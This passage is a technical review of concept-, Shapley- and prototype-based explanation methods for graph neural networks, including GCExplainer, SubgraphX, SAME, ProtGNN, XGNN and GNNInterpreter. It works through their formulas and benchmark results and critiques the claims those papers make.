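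Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021), in *GCExplainer*, select real neighbourhoods without any activation rules. Their targets are the centres of clusters in the embedding space. The method has four steps:

1. Run the network on the data and collect the embeddings of all nodes from the last message-passing layer.
2. Divide them into $k$ clusters with k-means, which places $k$ centres so that the nodes are close to their nearest centre.
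3. Treat each cluster as a concept.
4. For each concept, show the neighbourhoods of the nodes closest to the centre, usually five, out to $n$ steps.

To explain the prediction for a node, the user looks up its cluster. The explanation for a whole graph combines the concepts of its nodes. The user also chooses $k$ and $n$, and Magister and colleagues consider this human involvement part of the method. They use 10 clusters for most of their node classification tasks and 30 for graph classification.

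On BA-Shapes, a graph with 80 planted houses, k-means grouped nodes with the same role in different houses, such as the bottom corners. Two other clustering algorithms tended to group nodes from the same house instead. Only the k-means clusters are useful for a model-level explanation.

GCExplainer has two quality measures. Completeness is the test accuracy of a decision tree that predicts the class from the concepts. Purity is the average edit distance between the neighbourhoods shown for a concept, so lower is better, and 0 means the neighbourhoods are identical. The table gives both, with purity averaged over the concepts.

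| Dataset | Completeness | Accuracy of the GNN | Purity (edit distance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.964 | 0.956 | 3.4 |
| BA-Community | 0.678 | 0.990 | 4.9 |
| BA-Grid | 1.000 | 0.952 | 0.0 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.949 | 0.955 | 1.2 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.965 | 0.957 | 3.1 |
| Mutagen | 0.713 | 0.869 | 7.0 |
| Reddit-Binary | 0.967 | 0.899 | 5.4 |

The mean completeness in this table is 0.891, but the paper's abstract gives 0.753. The accuracies for BA-Community and BA-Grid may also be swapped, since the appendix lists 95.2% and 99.0%. Magister and colleagues attribute the low completeness for BA-Community to the many nodes in the random base graph, which take up most of the concepts. For Mutagen, they suggest using more clusters.

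They also take a completeness score close to the network's accuracy as a sign that the concepts represent its reasoning well. This doesn't follow, because they train the tree on the true classes, not on the network's predictions. On Reddit-Binary the tree is right more often than the network, so it must disagree with the network on some graphs. The score measures how much the clusters reveal about the data. INSIDE-GNN's decision tree is a better test because it predicts the network's output.

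The purity scores cover only the three neighbourhoods closest to each centre, and only those with at most 15 nodes, because edit distances take so long to compute. The size limit can make a concept look better than it is. On BA-Shapes with 15 clusters, purity improves from 2.4 to a perfect 0.0 when the neighbourhoods grow from two steps to three, yet Magister and colleagues find the three-step neighbourhoods harder to read because they include more of the base graph. The score probably improved because most of these larger neighbourhoods exceeded 15 nodes and were left out of the average.

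A poor purity score can also understate how good a concept is. The network can't distinguish a ring of five identical atoms from a ring of six, so any clustering has to put their atoms together, but the edit distance counts the difference as an impurity.

### Criticism and later versions

A later paper by the same first author as *GCExplainer*, *Subgraph Concept Networks* (Magister, Norcliffe and colleagues, 2026), points out that such concepts explain only the node embeddings, and that pooling obscures them in graph classification. It attributes this to mean pooling, which dilutes the signal of a few important nodes. GCExplainer's networks used max pooling, but their results show a similar problem. On Reddit-Binary, completeness was between 0.92 and 0.97 for clusters from the message-passing layers but between 0.38 and 0.50 for clusters from the pooling layers, no better than guessing between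 two classes. The 2026 design divides each graph into soft subgraphs and predicts from them. It drops the purity score because edit distances are infeasible to compute for subgraphs of that size.

*Encoding Concepts in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) credits GCExplainer with providing the global explanations that had been missing. Its own method builds concepts into the network itself, so that a person can correct a wrong concept and change the prediction, but it cannot explain a network that has already been trained.

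In large graphs, the size of the neighbourhoods becomes an obstacle. Armgaan, Jain and colleagues (2025) note in *GnnXemplar* that a citation or financial network can have thousands of nodes within two steps of a single node. They still select real nodes, called exemplars, but by coverage instead of closeness to a centre. An exemplar covers another node of the same predicted class if the exemplar is among that node's $k$ nearest neighbours in the embedding space. The algorithm repeatedly adds the exemplar that covers the most uncovered nodes, which keeps it from picking several near-copies. It reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

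A language model then writes a rule for each exemplar in code, revises it where it disagrees with the network, and translates it into plain text. On eight datasets, the rules agreed with the network on 78% to 93% of the test nodes, and agreement fell when random nodes replaced the chosen exemplars. In a survey of 60 people, respondents preferred the text to a drawing of the subgraph in 200 of 300 choices. The preference was not significant for the one question with a deliberately small and simple subgraph, so for molecules a drawing may work just as well.

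### A shared feature that the network ignores

Seeing several examples side by side should help the reader tell what matters from what is accidental, provided the accidental features vary in the data. Suppose a layer has one component, with weight 1 for nitrogen and 0 for carbon and chlorine. We compute this component for a carbon with two neighbours, leaving out hydrogens as before.

| Neighbours of the carbon | Value of the component |
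|---|---|
| Nitrogen and chlorine | 0.41 |
| Nitrogen and carbon | 0.41 |
| Carbon and chlorine | 0 |

The component detects nitrogen, and exchanging the chlorine for a carbon makes no difference. If every carbon next to a nitrogen in the dataset also has a chlorine attached, all five examples nearest the cluster centre will show both atoms, and a reader will conclude that the network detects the combination. Purity will be perfect because the examples are identical. Even if one such carbon in ten had no chlorine, five examples drawn at random would all include chlorine 59% of the time.

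This problem has occurred in a language model. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports that the sentences in one dataset that most activated a particular neuron in BERT strongly suggested a concept related to song titles, but the top sentences from a different dataset had nothing to do with song titles.

GCExplainer's results for BA-Shapes can lead to the same mistake. In one concept, the neighbourhoods of the roof nodes include the edge that connects the house to the base graph, and Magister and colleagues conclude that this edge matters for predicting the top node. The network's embeddings do separate houses by where that edge attaches. But all top nodes belong to the same class regardless, so later layers may not use this difference.

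Real examples need extra information to avoid this. *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis* also shows a real graph for each concept, the one in which a neuron fires most strongly, but it colours the nodes. Each node's colour is given by the neuron's activation there, multiplied by the gradient of the class score with respect to the pooled neuron. This shows where the neuron fires, but not which neighbours made it fire. To find those neighbours, we can replace one atom at a time and run the network again. In the chlorine example, one replacement is enough.

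### Selected and generated graphs

A selected ego-graph has two clear advantages over a generated one. It exists in the data, and the network's response to it is a response to real data. However, it includes all its surroundings, which a generated graph can leave out, as in DISCERN's bare amine group. Generation can also produce impossible graphs. Kamal and colleagues show DISCERN's graphs next to their own medians, with the unrealistic parts crossed out in red.

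Generation isolates the pattern only if the score penalises irrelevant atoms. In the chlorine example, DISCERN's cosine would be the same with or without the chlorine, and the realism score might be higher with it if carbon-chlorine bonds are common in the data. Greedy pruning has the same weakness, since it removes an atom only if the cosine rises and so keeps atoms that make no difference.

*PAGE* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2022) takes an intermediate approach and looks for what several real graphs have in common. It clusters the pooled embeddings of a class's graphs, takes the $k$ graphs nearest a cluster's centre, and matches nodes across them by their embeddings until the matches form a connected subgraph. This drops any surroundings that vary between the graphs and doesn't require a generator. It would still keep the chlorine, because all the graphs share it. The user also has to know in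 advance how many patterns each class has.

Kamal and colleagues propose another combination, starting DISCERN's tree search from the median. That would require changes to DISCERN, because many third-layer ego-graphs already exceed its six-node limit and its search can only add edges. To get from a typical ego-graph to the part that activates the rule, the search would also have to remove atoms.

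## SubgraphX and ProtGNN: tree search inside a given graph

SubgraphX and ProtGNN use the same kind of tree search as DISCERN, but in the opposite direction. They start from a whole graph in the data and remove nodes until a small connected subgraph is left. SubgraphX searches for the subgraph that contributes most to a trained network's output. ProtGNN is a network with built-in explanations, and it searches for a subgraph whose embedding is close to a vector learned during training.

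### How SubgraphX prunes a graph

*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* introduces SubgraphX, which puts the input graph at the root of a search tree. Each move down the tree removes one node and its edges. If this disconnects the graph, the search keeps only the largest connected piece. A descent ends when the subgraph is no larger than a size the user sets. After 20 descents, SubgraphX returns the best of the final subgraphs.

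At each step, the search considers removing at most 12 nodes, usually those with the lowest degree, so a molecule shrinks from the outside in. Starting with the highest-degree nodes breaks the graph up sooner. On 50 molecules from BBBP, this cut the average time from 107 seconds to 22 but lowered Fidelity+ from 0.66 to 0.61.

SubgraphX can score every subgraph it reaches, so it doesn't need the random completions that DISCERN uses. It also differs from UCB1 in multiplying the exploration bonus by the subgraph's own score. A branch that begins with a low-scoring subgraph therefore gets little exploration, even if removing a few more atoms would have led to a good one.

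### Shapley values

The simplest score for a subgraph would be the network's output on that subgraph alone. This ignores how the subgraph interacts with the rest of the graph, so SubgraphX uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. The candidate subgraph $C$ counts as one player and each remaining node is another. If $P$ is the set of players and $f(S)$ is the predicted probability of the class when only the players in $S$ are present, the Shapley value of $C$ is

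$$\phi(C) = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{C\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{C\}) - f(S)\big]$$

Suppose the players join one at a time in random order. With these weights, the Shapley value is the average change in the output when $C$ joins.

For example, suppose $C$ contains a chemical group that makes the network predict "mutagenic", and two other atoms, $b$ and $c$, together form a second copy of the group. The network predicts "mutagenic" with probability 0.9 if at least one complete group is present and 0.1 otherwise.

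| Already present | Probability without C | Probability with C | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1/3 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1/6 |
| c | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1/6 |
| b and c | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1/3 |

The Shapley value of $C$ is 0.8 × 2/3 ≈ 0.53. Deleting $C$ from the complete molecule would change nothing, so its Fidelity+ would be zero. The atoms $b$ and $c$ get about 0.13 each, and the three values add up to 0.8, the difference between the complete molecule and an empty one.

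The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four fairness conditions. One is that the shares add up to the total gain, and another is that a player who never changes the output gets nothing. But these conditions apply within a single game, and SubgraphX compares candidates from different games. Suppose the group in $C$ also consists of two atoms. If we make $b$ and $c$ the candidate and treat the atoms of $C$ as separate players, $b$ and $c$ also score 0.53. The two groups' scores then add up to 1.07, although the total gain is only 0.8.

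The search also needs its size limit because the whole molecule scores 0.8, higher than either group. Adding an atom that has no effect leaves a candidate's score unchanged, so only the size limit excludes such atoms.

### Two approximations

The number of sets $S$ doubles with every additional player, so SubgraphX makes two approximations. It first restricts the players to nodes within $L$ steps of the candidate, where $L$ is the number of layers, and keeps all nodes further away switched off. The paper's reason is that a subgraph interacts mostly with nodes in this range, but distant parts of a graph can still interact in the pooling and classifier layers. If $b$ and $c$ were more than three steps from $C$ in a three-layer network, they would be switched off in every comparison, and $C$ would score 0.8 instead of 0.53.

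SubgraphX then draws 100 random sets $S$ and averages the changes. This estimates the Shapley value only if each set consists of the players that come before $C$ in a random order. If every set were equally likely, the average in the example would be 0.60. The paper doesn't specify which of these sampling methods it uses.

SubgraphX switches a node off by setting its input vector to zeros. It leaves the node's edges in place because GNNs react strongly to changes in structure, so the neighbouring atoms keep their correct degrees. But an atom with an all-zero vector belongs to no element, so the network is still responding to inputs it never saw in training.

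Each score takes 200 runs of the network, two per random set. A step with 12 possible removals can therefore take 2,400 runs.

### Fidelity and run time

The experiments cover three types of GNN and five datasets: BBBP, BA-2motifs, MUTAG, Graph-SST2 and BA-Shape, which is the same as BA-Shapes. MUTAG has 188 molecules and is much smaller than Mutagen. Graph-SST2 contains about 70,000 sentences from a sentiment dataset, with words as nodes and grammatical relations as edges.

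At similar levels of sparsity, SubgraphX had a higher Fidelity+ than GNNExplainer and PGExplainer in five of six combinations of dataset and network. The exception was BA-Shape, where PGExplainer was slightly better. SubgraphX also beat a version of itself that used the same tree search but scored each subgraph by the network's output on that subgraph alone. Only the search target differs between the two versions, so the gain must come from the Shapley value. This kind of comparison was missing for DISCERN.

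SubgraphX's lead over GNNExplainer is harder to interpret because the measure somewhat favours SubgraphX. Fidelity+ in these experiments removes nodes by setting their vectors to zero, as SubgraphX does when it computes its score. GNNExplainer instead looks for edges that preserve the prediction on their own.

The paper measured run times on 50 BBBP molecules with an average of 25 atoms.

| Method | Seconds per molecule | Fidelity+ |
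|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 77.8 | 0.55 |
| SubgraphX with all nodes as players, 1,000 random sets | 865.4 | 0.53 |
| SubgraphX with every set of nearby players | over 36,000 | – |
| GNNExplainer | 16.2 | 0.19 |
| PGExplainer | 0.02, after 362 of training | 0.18 |

The paper describes SubgraphX's fidelity as 300% higher than that of GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, but it is about three times as high, or 200% higher. The paper also attributes the elevenfold speed-up over the version with all nodes to SubgraphX's approximations. Most of that speed-up probably comes from drawing 100 random sets instead of 1,000 rather than from leaving out distant nodes. The two versions' similar fidelity suggests that neither shortcut does much harm on BBBP.

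Several of the examples are convincing. SubgraphX marked the planted house in a correctly classified BA-2motifs graph and the carbon rings in two mutagenic molecules. It also marked "truly going to inspire" in a negative film review that the network had classified as positive. This last example is the most useful because it shows a plausible reason for the network's mistake.

### SAME: growing several pieces

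Pruning can leave only one connected piece. If a prediction depends on two groups at opposite ends of a molecule, SubgraphX has to include the atoms between them or lose one of the groups. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *SAME*, avoid this by building the explanation up from single nodes in two stages:

1. A first tree search starts from a node and adds neighbouring nodes one at a time, up to a maximum of two to five nodes depending on the dataset. It scores each piece by the same approximate Shapley value.
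2. A second tree search combines the seven best pieces, which don't have to touch, and scores each combination as a single player.

The table shows Fidelity+ averaged over sparsities from 0.5 to 0.8. Grad-CAM is a gradient method, and GStarX scores single nodes using a different game-theoretic value.

| Method | BBBP | MUTAG | Graph-SST2 | Graph-SST5 | BA-2motifs | BA-Shapes | Run time in seconds |
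|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.226 | 0.261 | 0.257 | 0.229 | 0.472 | – | 0.1–0.4 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.148 | 0.188 | 0.143 | 0.170 | 0.442 | 0.154 | 1.9–19 |
| PGExplainer | 0.197 | 0.156 | 0.219 | 0.207 | 0.431 | 0.135 | 0.1–0.4 |
| SubgraphX | 0.433 | 0.379 | 0.262 | 0.283 | 0.493 | 0.181 | 27–163 |
| GStarX | 0.117 | 0.656 | 0.183 | 0.186 | 0.476 | – | 25–85 |
| SAME | 0.489 | 0.702 | 0.373 | 0.393 | 0.549 | 0.214 | 6–14 |

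In the table, SAME performs best on every dataset and is 3 to 27 times as fast as SubgraphX. Its lead is clearest on the two sentiment datasets and smaller than one standard deviation on BBBP and MUTAG. SubgraphX again beats GNNExplainer and PGExplainer by a large margin on BBBP, but on Graph-SST2 it barely beats Grad-CAM, which takes about a hundredth of the time.

In an appendix, Ye and colleagues report that single-node pieces often gave the highest fidelity. On 30 graphs from Graph-SST5, Fidelity+ was 0.394 with single words and 0.364 with pieces of up to three words. They chose larger pieces anyway, because scattered nodes are hard for people to understand. The connected subgraphs in SubgraphX and SAME are therefore partly meant to help the reader, and they don't show that the network treats each subgraph as a unit.

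Ye and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a tree search can end up from the best explanation. The bound assumes that scores become more alike deeper in the tree, and it covers tree searches in general. They support the claim that growing works better than pruning with an example with two separated groups and with the experiments. They acknowledge that the fairness conditions no longer hold once the Shapley value is approximate, and that large graphs still require a lot of computation.

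### ProtGNN: classifying by similarity

SubgraphX needs only a network's inputs and outputs, so it works on any trained GNN, whereas ProtGNN requires a new network. *ProtGNN* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) argues that an explanation computed after training may misrepresent how the network makes its predictions, and that a network should instead base its predictions on the explanation itself.

The first part of ProtGNN is an ordinary GNN with pooling, which turns the input graph into a single vector $h$. The network also stores five prototypes per class. Each prototype $p_k$ is a vector of the same length as $h$, and the network adjusts it during training. The similarity between the graph and a prototype depends only on the distance between their vectors:

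$$\mathrm{sim}(p_k, h) = \log \frac{\lVert p_k - h\rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert p_k - h\rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the similarity is 9.21 for identical vectors, 4.61 at a squared distance of 0.01, 0.69 at 1 and 0.10 at 10. A final layer scores each class with a weighted sum of the similarities, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. At the start of training, a prototype has weight 1 for its own class and 0 for the others.

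Suppose there are two prototypes per class and the weights still have their starting values. A molecule has squared distances of 0.01 and 1 from the "mutagenic" prototypes, and 1 and 10 from the "not mutagenic" ones. The scores are 4.61 + 0.69 = 5.30 for "mutagenic" and 0.69 + 0.10 = 0.79 for "not mutagenic", so the probability of "mutagenic" is 99%. Without the nearest prototype, it would be 48%. We can work out exactly how much each prototype contributes to a prediction in this way.

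Training minimises the usual classification error plus three penalties:

$$\text{Loss} = \text{Cross-entropy} + 0.10\,\mathrm{Clst} + 0.05\,\mathrm{Sep} + 0.01\,\mathrm{Div}$$

- The cluster penalty $\mathrm{Clst}$ is the average squared distance from each training graph to the nearest prototype of its own class.
- The separation penalty $\mathrm{Sep}$ is minus the average squared distance to the nearest prototype of any other class, so it pushes graphs away from those prototypes.
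- The diversity penalty $\mathrm{Div}$ applies when two prototypes of the same class have a cosine similarity above 0.3.

Without the diversity penalty, some prototypes on BBBP were nearly identical. Accuracy rose steeply as Zhang and colleagues added prototypes, but levelled off at around five per class.

### Finding a subgraph for each prototype

A prototype is only a vector, so a person can't read it. ProtGNN therefore replaces it at intervals with the embedding of a real subgraph, a step called projection:

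$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{\tilde h \in \mathcal{H}_j} \lVert \tilde h - p_j \rVert$$

Here $\mathcal{H}_j$ contains the embeddings of subgraphs of the training graphs in the prototype's class. To find an embedding close to the prototype, ProtGNN runs a tree search that prunes training graphs much as SubgraphX does, using the same formula to choose branches. It removes low-degree nodes at the edge of the graph, allows up to 10 moves per step, and stops at five nodes. The reward is the similarity between the subgraph's embedding and the prototype, so the search doesn't use the model's output. After 100 rounds of training, ProtGNN performs the projection every 50 rounds.

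Projection differs from a search for an illustration because it replaces the prototype vector. DISCERN leaves a rule unchanged even when the graph it finds fits the rule poorly. ProtGNN instead replaces the prototype with the embedding of the match its search finds, even a mediocre one, and training continues with the new vector. The prototype and its subgraph then correspond exactly, at least until the next training step changes the prototype or the network. If training stops between projections, the subgraph shown to the user is only an approximation.

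In the basic version, $h$ represents the entire input graph, while a prototype represents a small subgraph. A high similarity therefore doesn't mean that the input contains the subgraph. For example, if the prototype is the embedding of graph A (the three heavy atoms of ethylamine) and the input is two separate copies of graph A, maximum pooling gives identical vectors and a similarity of 9.21. With sum pooling, the input's vector is twice as long as the prototype, and the similarity falls to 0.09, although the input contains graph A twice. Zhang and colleagues allow both types of pooling.

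A second version, ProtGNN+, compares each prototype with part of the input. Like PGExplainer, it trains a small network to weight the edges, but this network also takes the prototype as input. It learns to make the weighted subgraph as similar to the prototype as possible while keeping the total edge weight to about 10. The edges are fractional again, but running a tree search for every input would have been too slow. Training on BBBP took 178 seconds for an ordinary graph convolutional network, 506 for ProtGNN, 633 for ProtGNN+, and over two hours for ProtGNN+ with tree search.

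The ProtGNN paper proves that ProtGNN+ gives the same prediction as ProtGNN if the embeddings of the selected parts are close enough to that of the whole graph and the top two class scores are far enough apart. With five prototypes per class, the required gap between the scores is at least 6.9. In a task with two classes, that means a predicted probability above 99.9%, so the theorem doesn't cover less confident predictions.

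### Accuracy and examples

The table compares accuracy in percent for two types of GNN, averaged over three random splits of the data. Graph-Twitter contains tweets in three sentiment classes.

| Dataset | GCN | ProtGNN (GCN) | ProtGNN+ (GCN) | GIN | ProtGNN (GIN) | ProtGNN+ (GIN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 73.3 | 76.7 | 73.3 | 93.3 | 90.7 | 91.7 |
| BBBP | 84.6 | 89.4 | 88.0 | 86.2 | 86.5 | 85.9 |
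| Graph-SST2 | 89.7 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 92.0 | 92.3 |
| Graph-Twitter | 67.5 | 68.9 | 66.1 | 66.2 | 75.2 | 76.5 |
| BA-Shape | 91.9 | 95.7 | 94.3 | 92.9 | 95.2 | 95.5 |

ProtGNN was more accurate than the original network in 12 of 15 comparisons, which include a third type of network, the graph attention network. Many of the differences are too small to matter. A MUTAG test set has about 19 molecules, so a single molecule changes the accuracy by 5 points. The results support the more modest claim that adding prototypes does not reduce accuracy much. *Towards Prototype-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Network* (2022) reported similar accuracy on Graph-SST2, with 86.5% for ProtGNN and 87.2% for an ordinary graph convolutional network, although ProtGNN's results varied more between runs.

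In Zhang and colleagues' examples from MUTAG, the prototypes for "mutagenic" include NO₂ groups and carbon rings, and ProtGNN+ marks similar parts in a new molecule. In their example from Graph-SST2, the network classifies a sentence about a film for grandparents and grandchildren as positive and marks the words "never worry about bored". The sentence is much more similar to positive prototypes such as "kind of entertainment love to have" than to negative ones such as "embarrassed by invention". The marked words and the positive prototype have little in common except their sentiment. The explanation shows which training phrase is close to the sentence, but the reader has to guess why.

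### From similarity to decision

SubgraphX and ProtGNN can score the same subgraph differently. A carbon chain that occurs in every molecule of a class may have an embedding close to a prototype, and so score well in ProtGNN, but SubgraphX gives it a score of zero if removing it doesn't affect the output. A single atom may score well in SubgraphX because removing it changes the prediction, even if its embedding is far from every prototype.

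ProtGNN is designed to remove this difference, since similarity to the prototypes determines its output. Zhang and colleagues conclude that its explanations are always faithful to the network's decisions. This is true of the similarity scores, because we can calculate the prediction by hand from $h$ and the prototypes. We cannot do this with DISCERN's activation rules, since a neuron can fire without affecting the later layers. ProtGNN has only one layer after the similarities, and that layer's weights are easy to inspect.

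The claim doesn't extend to the subgraphs in the pictures. The encoder that computes $h$ is still an ordinary GNN, which can give different graphs the same embedding. Under maximum pooling, graph A and its doubled version would be equally good pictures of the same prototype. If a prototype's subgraph contains a nitro group and part of a ring, the similarity score doesn't show which of them made a new molecule similar to the prototype. The design therefore explains how the model gets from $h$ to a decision, but not how it computes $h$ from the graph.

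ProtGNN+ narrows that second gap by showing a part of the input for each prototype. But a second trained network selects that part, and the user has no explanation for that network's choices.

*Interpretable Prototype-based Graph Information Bottleneck* (2023) introduces PGIB, a method that ties the prototypes more closely to the input. During training, PGIB selects a key subgraph that should be informative about the class when combined with a prototype, but should contain as little information as possible about the rest of the input. The classifier then compares prototypes with this subgraph instead of the whole graph. However, *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that the smallest subgraph that identifies a class can be a completely unfaithful explanation on some tasks.

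### Removing the prototypes

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, object that the papers on ProtGNN and PGIB evaluate explanations only for individual inputs. They never check whether a prototype characterises its class. Liu and colleagues test this by silencing prototypes, which resembles the test for activation patterns that nobody seems to have run on DISCERN's rules:

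1. Select the prototypes whose weights differ most between the classes.
2. Set their similarities to zero and record the probability of the true class.
3. Restore them, set all the other similarities to zero, and record the probability again.
4. Subtract the first probability from the second and average over the test graphs.

The result equals Fidelity+ minus Fidelity− and should be high if the prediction depends mainly on the selected prototypes. On MUTAG, ProtGNN's result was 0.5 percentage points when half the prototypes were selected and −3.6 when a quarter were, so the selected prototypes were no better at predicting the class than the others. For PGIB, the result was about −20 points at several sparsity levels, so the prototypes that looked most discriminative were clearly worse than the rest.

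Liu and colleagues conclude that neither method gives effective explanations of a class. ProtGNN's selection step may be partly responsible. Its prototypes all start with the same difference in weight between the classes, so the ranking depends on small changes made during training. The weights also don't measure how close the prototypes are to actual graphs. In the example with two prototypes per class, the weights were equal, but one prototype contributed 4.61 to the score and another 0.69. Ranking prototypes by their average contribution would be a fairer test. The result still matters to users, who might otherwise assume that the prototype with the largest weight is the most important.

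The prototypes also looked different when Liu and colleagues trained ProtGNN with its published code. The top prototype for "mutagenic" on MUTAG didn't contain the NO₂ group that Zhang and colleagues show. On BA-2motifs, one of the top four prototypes for the house class contained the house along with irrelevant nodes, and none of those for the ring class showed the ring. PGIB found the ring but missed the house, and it associated NO₂ with the non-mutagenic class. Liu and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, because they were comparing these methods with their own, GraphOracle, which found the expected motifs in all these cases. Finding the expected motifs also doesn't prove that a network uses them. But a prototype that appears in one training run and not in another is weak evidence for general claims about mutagenicity.

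*DGPExplainer* (2026) warns that prototypes computed after training, such as those of PAGE, may be artefacts of the extraction method. ProtGNN's prototypes can't be artefacts in that sense, because they are built into the network and used to make its predictions. However, their subgraphs still depend on a search that runs for only 20 iterations.

*AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* notes that researchers have mostly judged networks like ProtGNN by looking at pictures of what they learned. It proposes a more direct test: change the nodes or edges of a model-level explanation and check whether the explanations of individual predictions change too. For ProtGNN, we could remove the nitro group from a prototype's subgraph, use the new embedding as the prototype, and explain the same molecules again. If ProtGNN+ still marked the nitro groups in those molecules, the nitro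 group in the original subgraph would not be the reason for the match.

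## XGNN and GNNInterpreter: generating a graph for a whole class

XGNN and GNNInterpreter generate a small graph for each class that a network can predict. They optimise for the class's output score instead of using activation rules or prototypes, so their graphs are directly connected to the prediction, unlike DISCERN's. XGNN learns by trial and error how to build a graph, while GNNInterpreter follows the gradient of the score. If gradients work as well as a search, generating an explanation may not require one.

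For image classifiers, the usual technique is input optimisation, which starts from random pixels and changes them along the gradient until the class score is high. The 2020 survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* points out that this doesn't work directly on graphs because their structure is discrete.

### XGNN: learning where to add an edge

*XGNN* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2020) treats graph generation as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. The state is a partial graph, which starts as a single node. Each action adds one edge, either between two existing nodes or from an existing node to a new one with a label from a fixed list. A small second GNN, the generator, chooses the edge by sampling its start node and then its end node from probabilities it computes.

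The reward for an edge that turns the graph into $G$ is

$$R = \Big(p_c(G) - \frac{1}{C}\Big) + \lambda_1\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(p_c(G^{(j)}) - \frac{1}{C}\Big) + \lambda_2 R_{\text{rule}}$$

Here $p_c$ is the predicted probability of the target class, $C$ is the number of classes, and $G^{(1)}, \dots, G^{(m)}$ are $m = 10$ completions of $G$. The last term is negative if the edge breaks a rule. The rules allow only one edge between two nodes, limit the number of nodes, and stop an atom from having more bonds than its valency permits.

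Suppose there are two classes and $\lambda_1 = 1$. If an edge raises the probability of "mutagenic" to 0.7 and the completions average 0.8, the reward is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, and training makes the generator more likely to choose that edge. If the probabilities are instead 0.3 and 0.4, the reward is −0.3, so training makes the edge less likely and XGNN removes it from the current graph.

XGNN and DISCERN's tree search both need only the outputs of the GNN they explain, not its gradients. Both also add edges one at a time and judge partial graphs by completing them. Tree search keeps separate statistics for each partial graph, whereas XGNN stores what it learns in the generator's weights and can apply it to new partial graphs.

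Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two graph convolutional networks. One separates graphs with cycles from graphs without, in a synthetic dataset called Is_Acyclic. The graphs generated for "cyclic" always contained a cycle and those for "acyclic" never did, so they conclude that the network very likely detects cycles. But the network receives the node degrees as input, so it could simply detect nodes with one neighbour. Every tree has such nodes, while the cyclic graphs include grids, rings, wheels and circular ladders, in which every node has at least two neighbours. Testing the network on a ring with an extra node attached would help to distinguish the two rules, because that graph has both a cycle and a node with one neighbour.

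The other network classifies the molecules in MUTAG. The graphs generated for its "mutagenic" class contained carbon rings and NO₂ groups, and many of those for "non-mutagenic" contained chlorine.

### One graph for a varied class

Molecules can belong to the same class for different reasons. If nitro groups and amines both lead to the class "mutagenic", the highest-scoring graph may contain only one of them, and the reader won't learn about the other. One way to address this is to generate several graphs from different starting points. Yuan and colleagues did this for the "mutagenic" class with a limit of five atoms, starting from carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and several halogens. Some of the results again contained carbon rings and NO₂ groups.

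The network also classified the graph that started from chlorine as mutagenic, although chlorine had seemed to indicate the opposite class. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this may be a limitation of the network. It seems at least as likely that their first conclusion was too broad, since chlorine can appear in high-scoring non-mutagenic graphs without deciding the class by itself. Extra starting points are therefore useful for checking an interpretation, but they don't guarantee that the graphs cover all the reasons for a prediction, because the reward doesn't favour graphs that differ from earlier ones. For example, searches from nitrogen and oxygen can both end at the same nitro group.

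### GNNInterpreter: gradients through a random graph

*GNNInterpreter* (Wang and Shen) replaces the generator network with a table of probabilities. Each possible edge has its own probability of being present, and each node has a probability for each label. Edges and labels are all chosen independently. Gradient ascent adjusts the probabilities.

A draw of whole edges and labels would block the gradient, so the method draws soft ones. For edges it uses the same formula as PGExplainer, with a temperature $\tau$. For the label of a node with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, it draws a random number $\epsilon_k$ between 0 and 1 for each label and computes

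$$\tilde x_k = \frac{\exp\big((\ln p_k + g_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_l \exp\big((\ln p_l + g_l)/\tau\big)}, \qquad g_k = -\ln(-\ln \epsilon_k)$$

Suppose the probabilities are 0.6 for carbon, 0.3 for nitrogen and 0.1 for oxygen, and the random numbers $\epsilon_k$ are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5. At $\tau = 1$ the soft label is (0.25, 0.68, 0.07), and at $\tau = 0.1$ it is almost exactly nitrogen. Over many draws, carbon gets the largest share 60% of the time, which matches its probability. Because the randomness comes only from the $\epsilon_k$, the soft label is a smooth function of the probabilities, and the gradient can pass through it.

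One run goes as follows:

1. Draw several soft graphs.
2. Run the GNN on each, passing messages between all pairs of nodes and weighting them by the soft edges.
3. Compute the average objective and its gradient with respect to the probabilities.
4. Adjust the probabilities and repeat until they settle.
5. Draw an ordinary graph with whole edges and labels.

The objective has two main terms:

$$\max\; \mathbb{E}_G\Big[\,s_c(G) + \mu \cos\big(h(G), \bar h_c\big)\Big]$$

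Here $s_c(G)$ is the score of class $c$ before the softmax, $h(G)$ is the pooled embedding, and $\bar h_c$ is the average embedding of the training graphs in the class. Unlike the probability in XGNN's reward, $s_c$ is not capped at 1, so repeating a useful group can keep raising it. A penalty on graphs with too many edges limits this growth, and another penalty favors connected graphs.

GNNInterpreter learns a distribution over graphs, but this does not solve the problem of the varied class, because the best distribution produces the same graph every time, apart from the effects of the penalties and the soft edges. Since edges and labels are independent, the expected objective is linear in each edge probability when the others are fixed. We can therefore move every edge probability to 0 or 1 without lowering the objective, and the same argument gives each node a single label. To find a different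 reason for the prediction, we would have to run the method again from other starting values.

### The average embedding as a target

The cosine term makes GNNInterpreter partly an embedding-matching method that uses gradients. The term is meant to keep the graph close to the data. When Wang and Shen removed it for the class "mutagenic" on MUTAG, the class score rose considerably, but the NO₂ groups disappeared from the graph.

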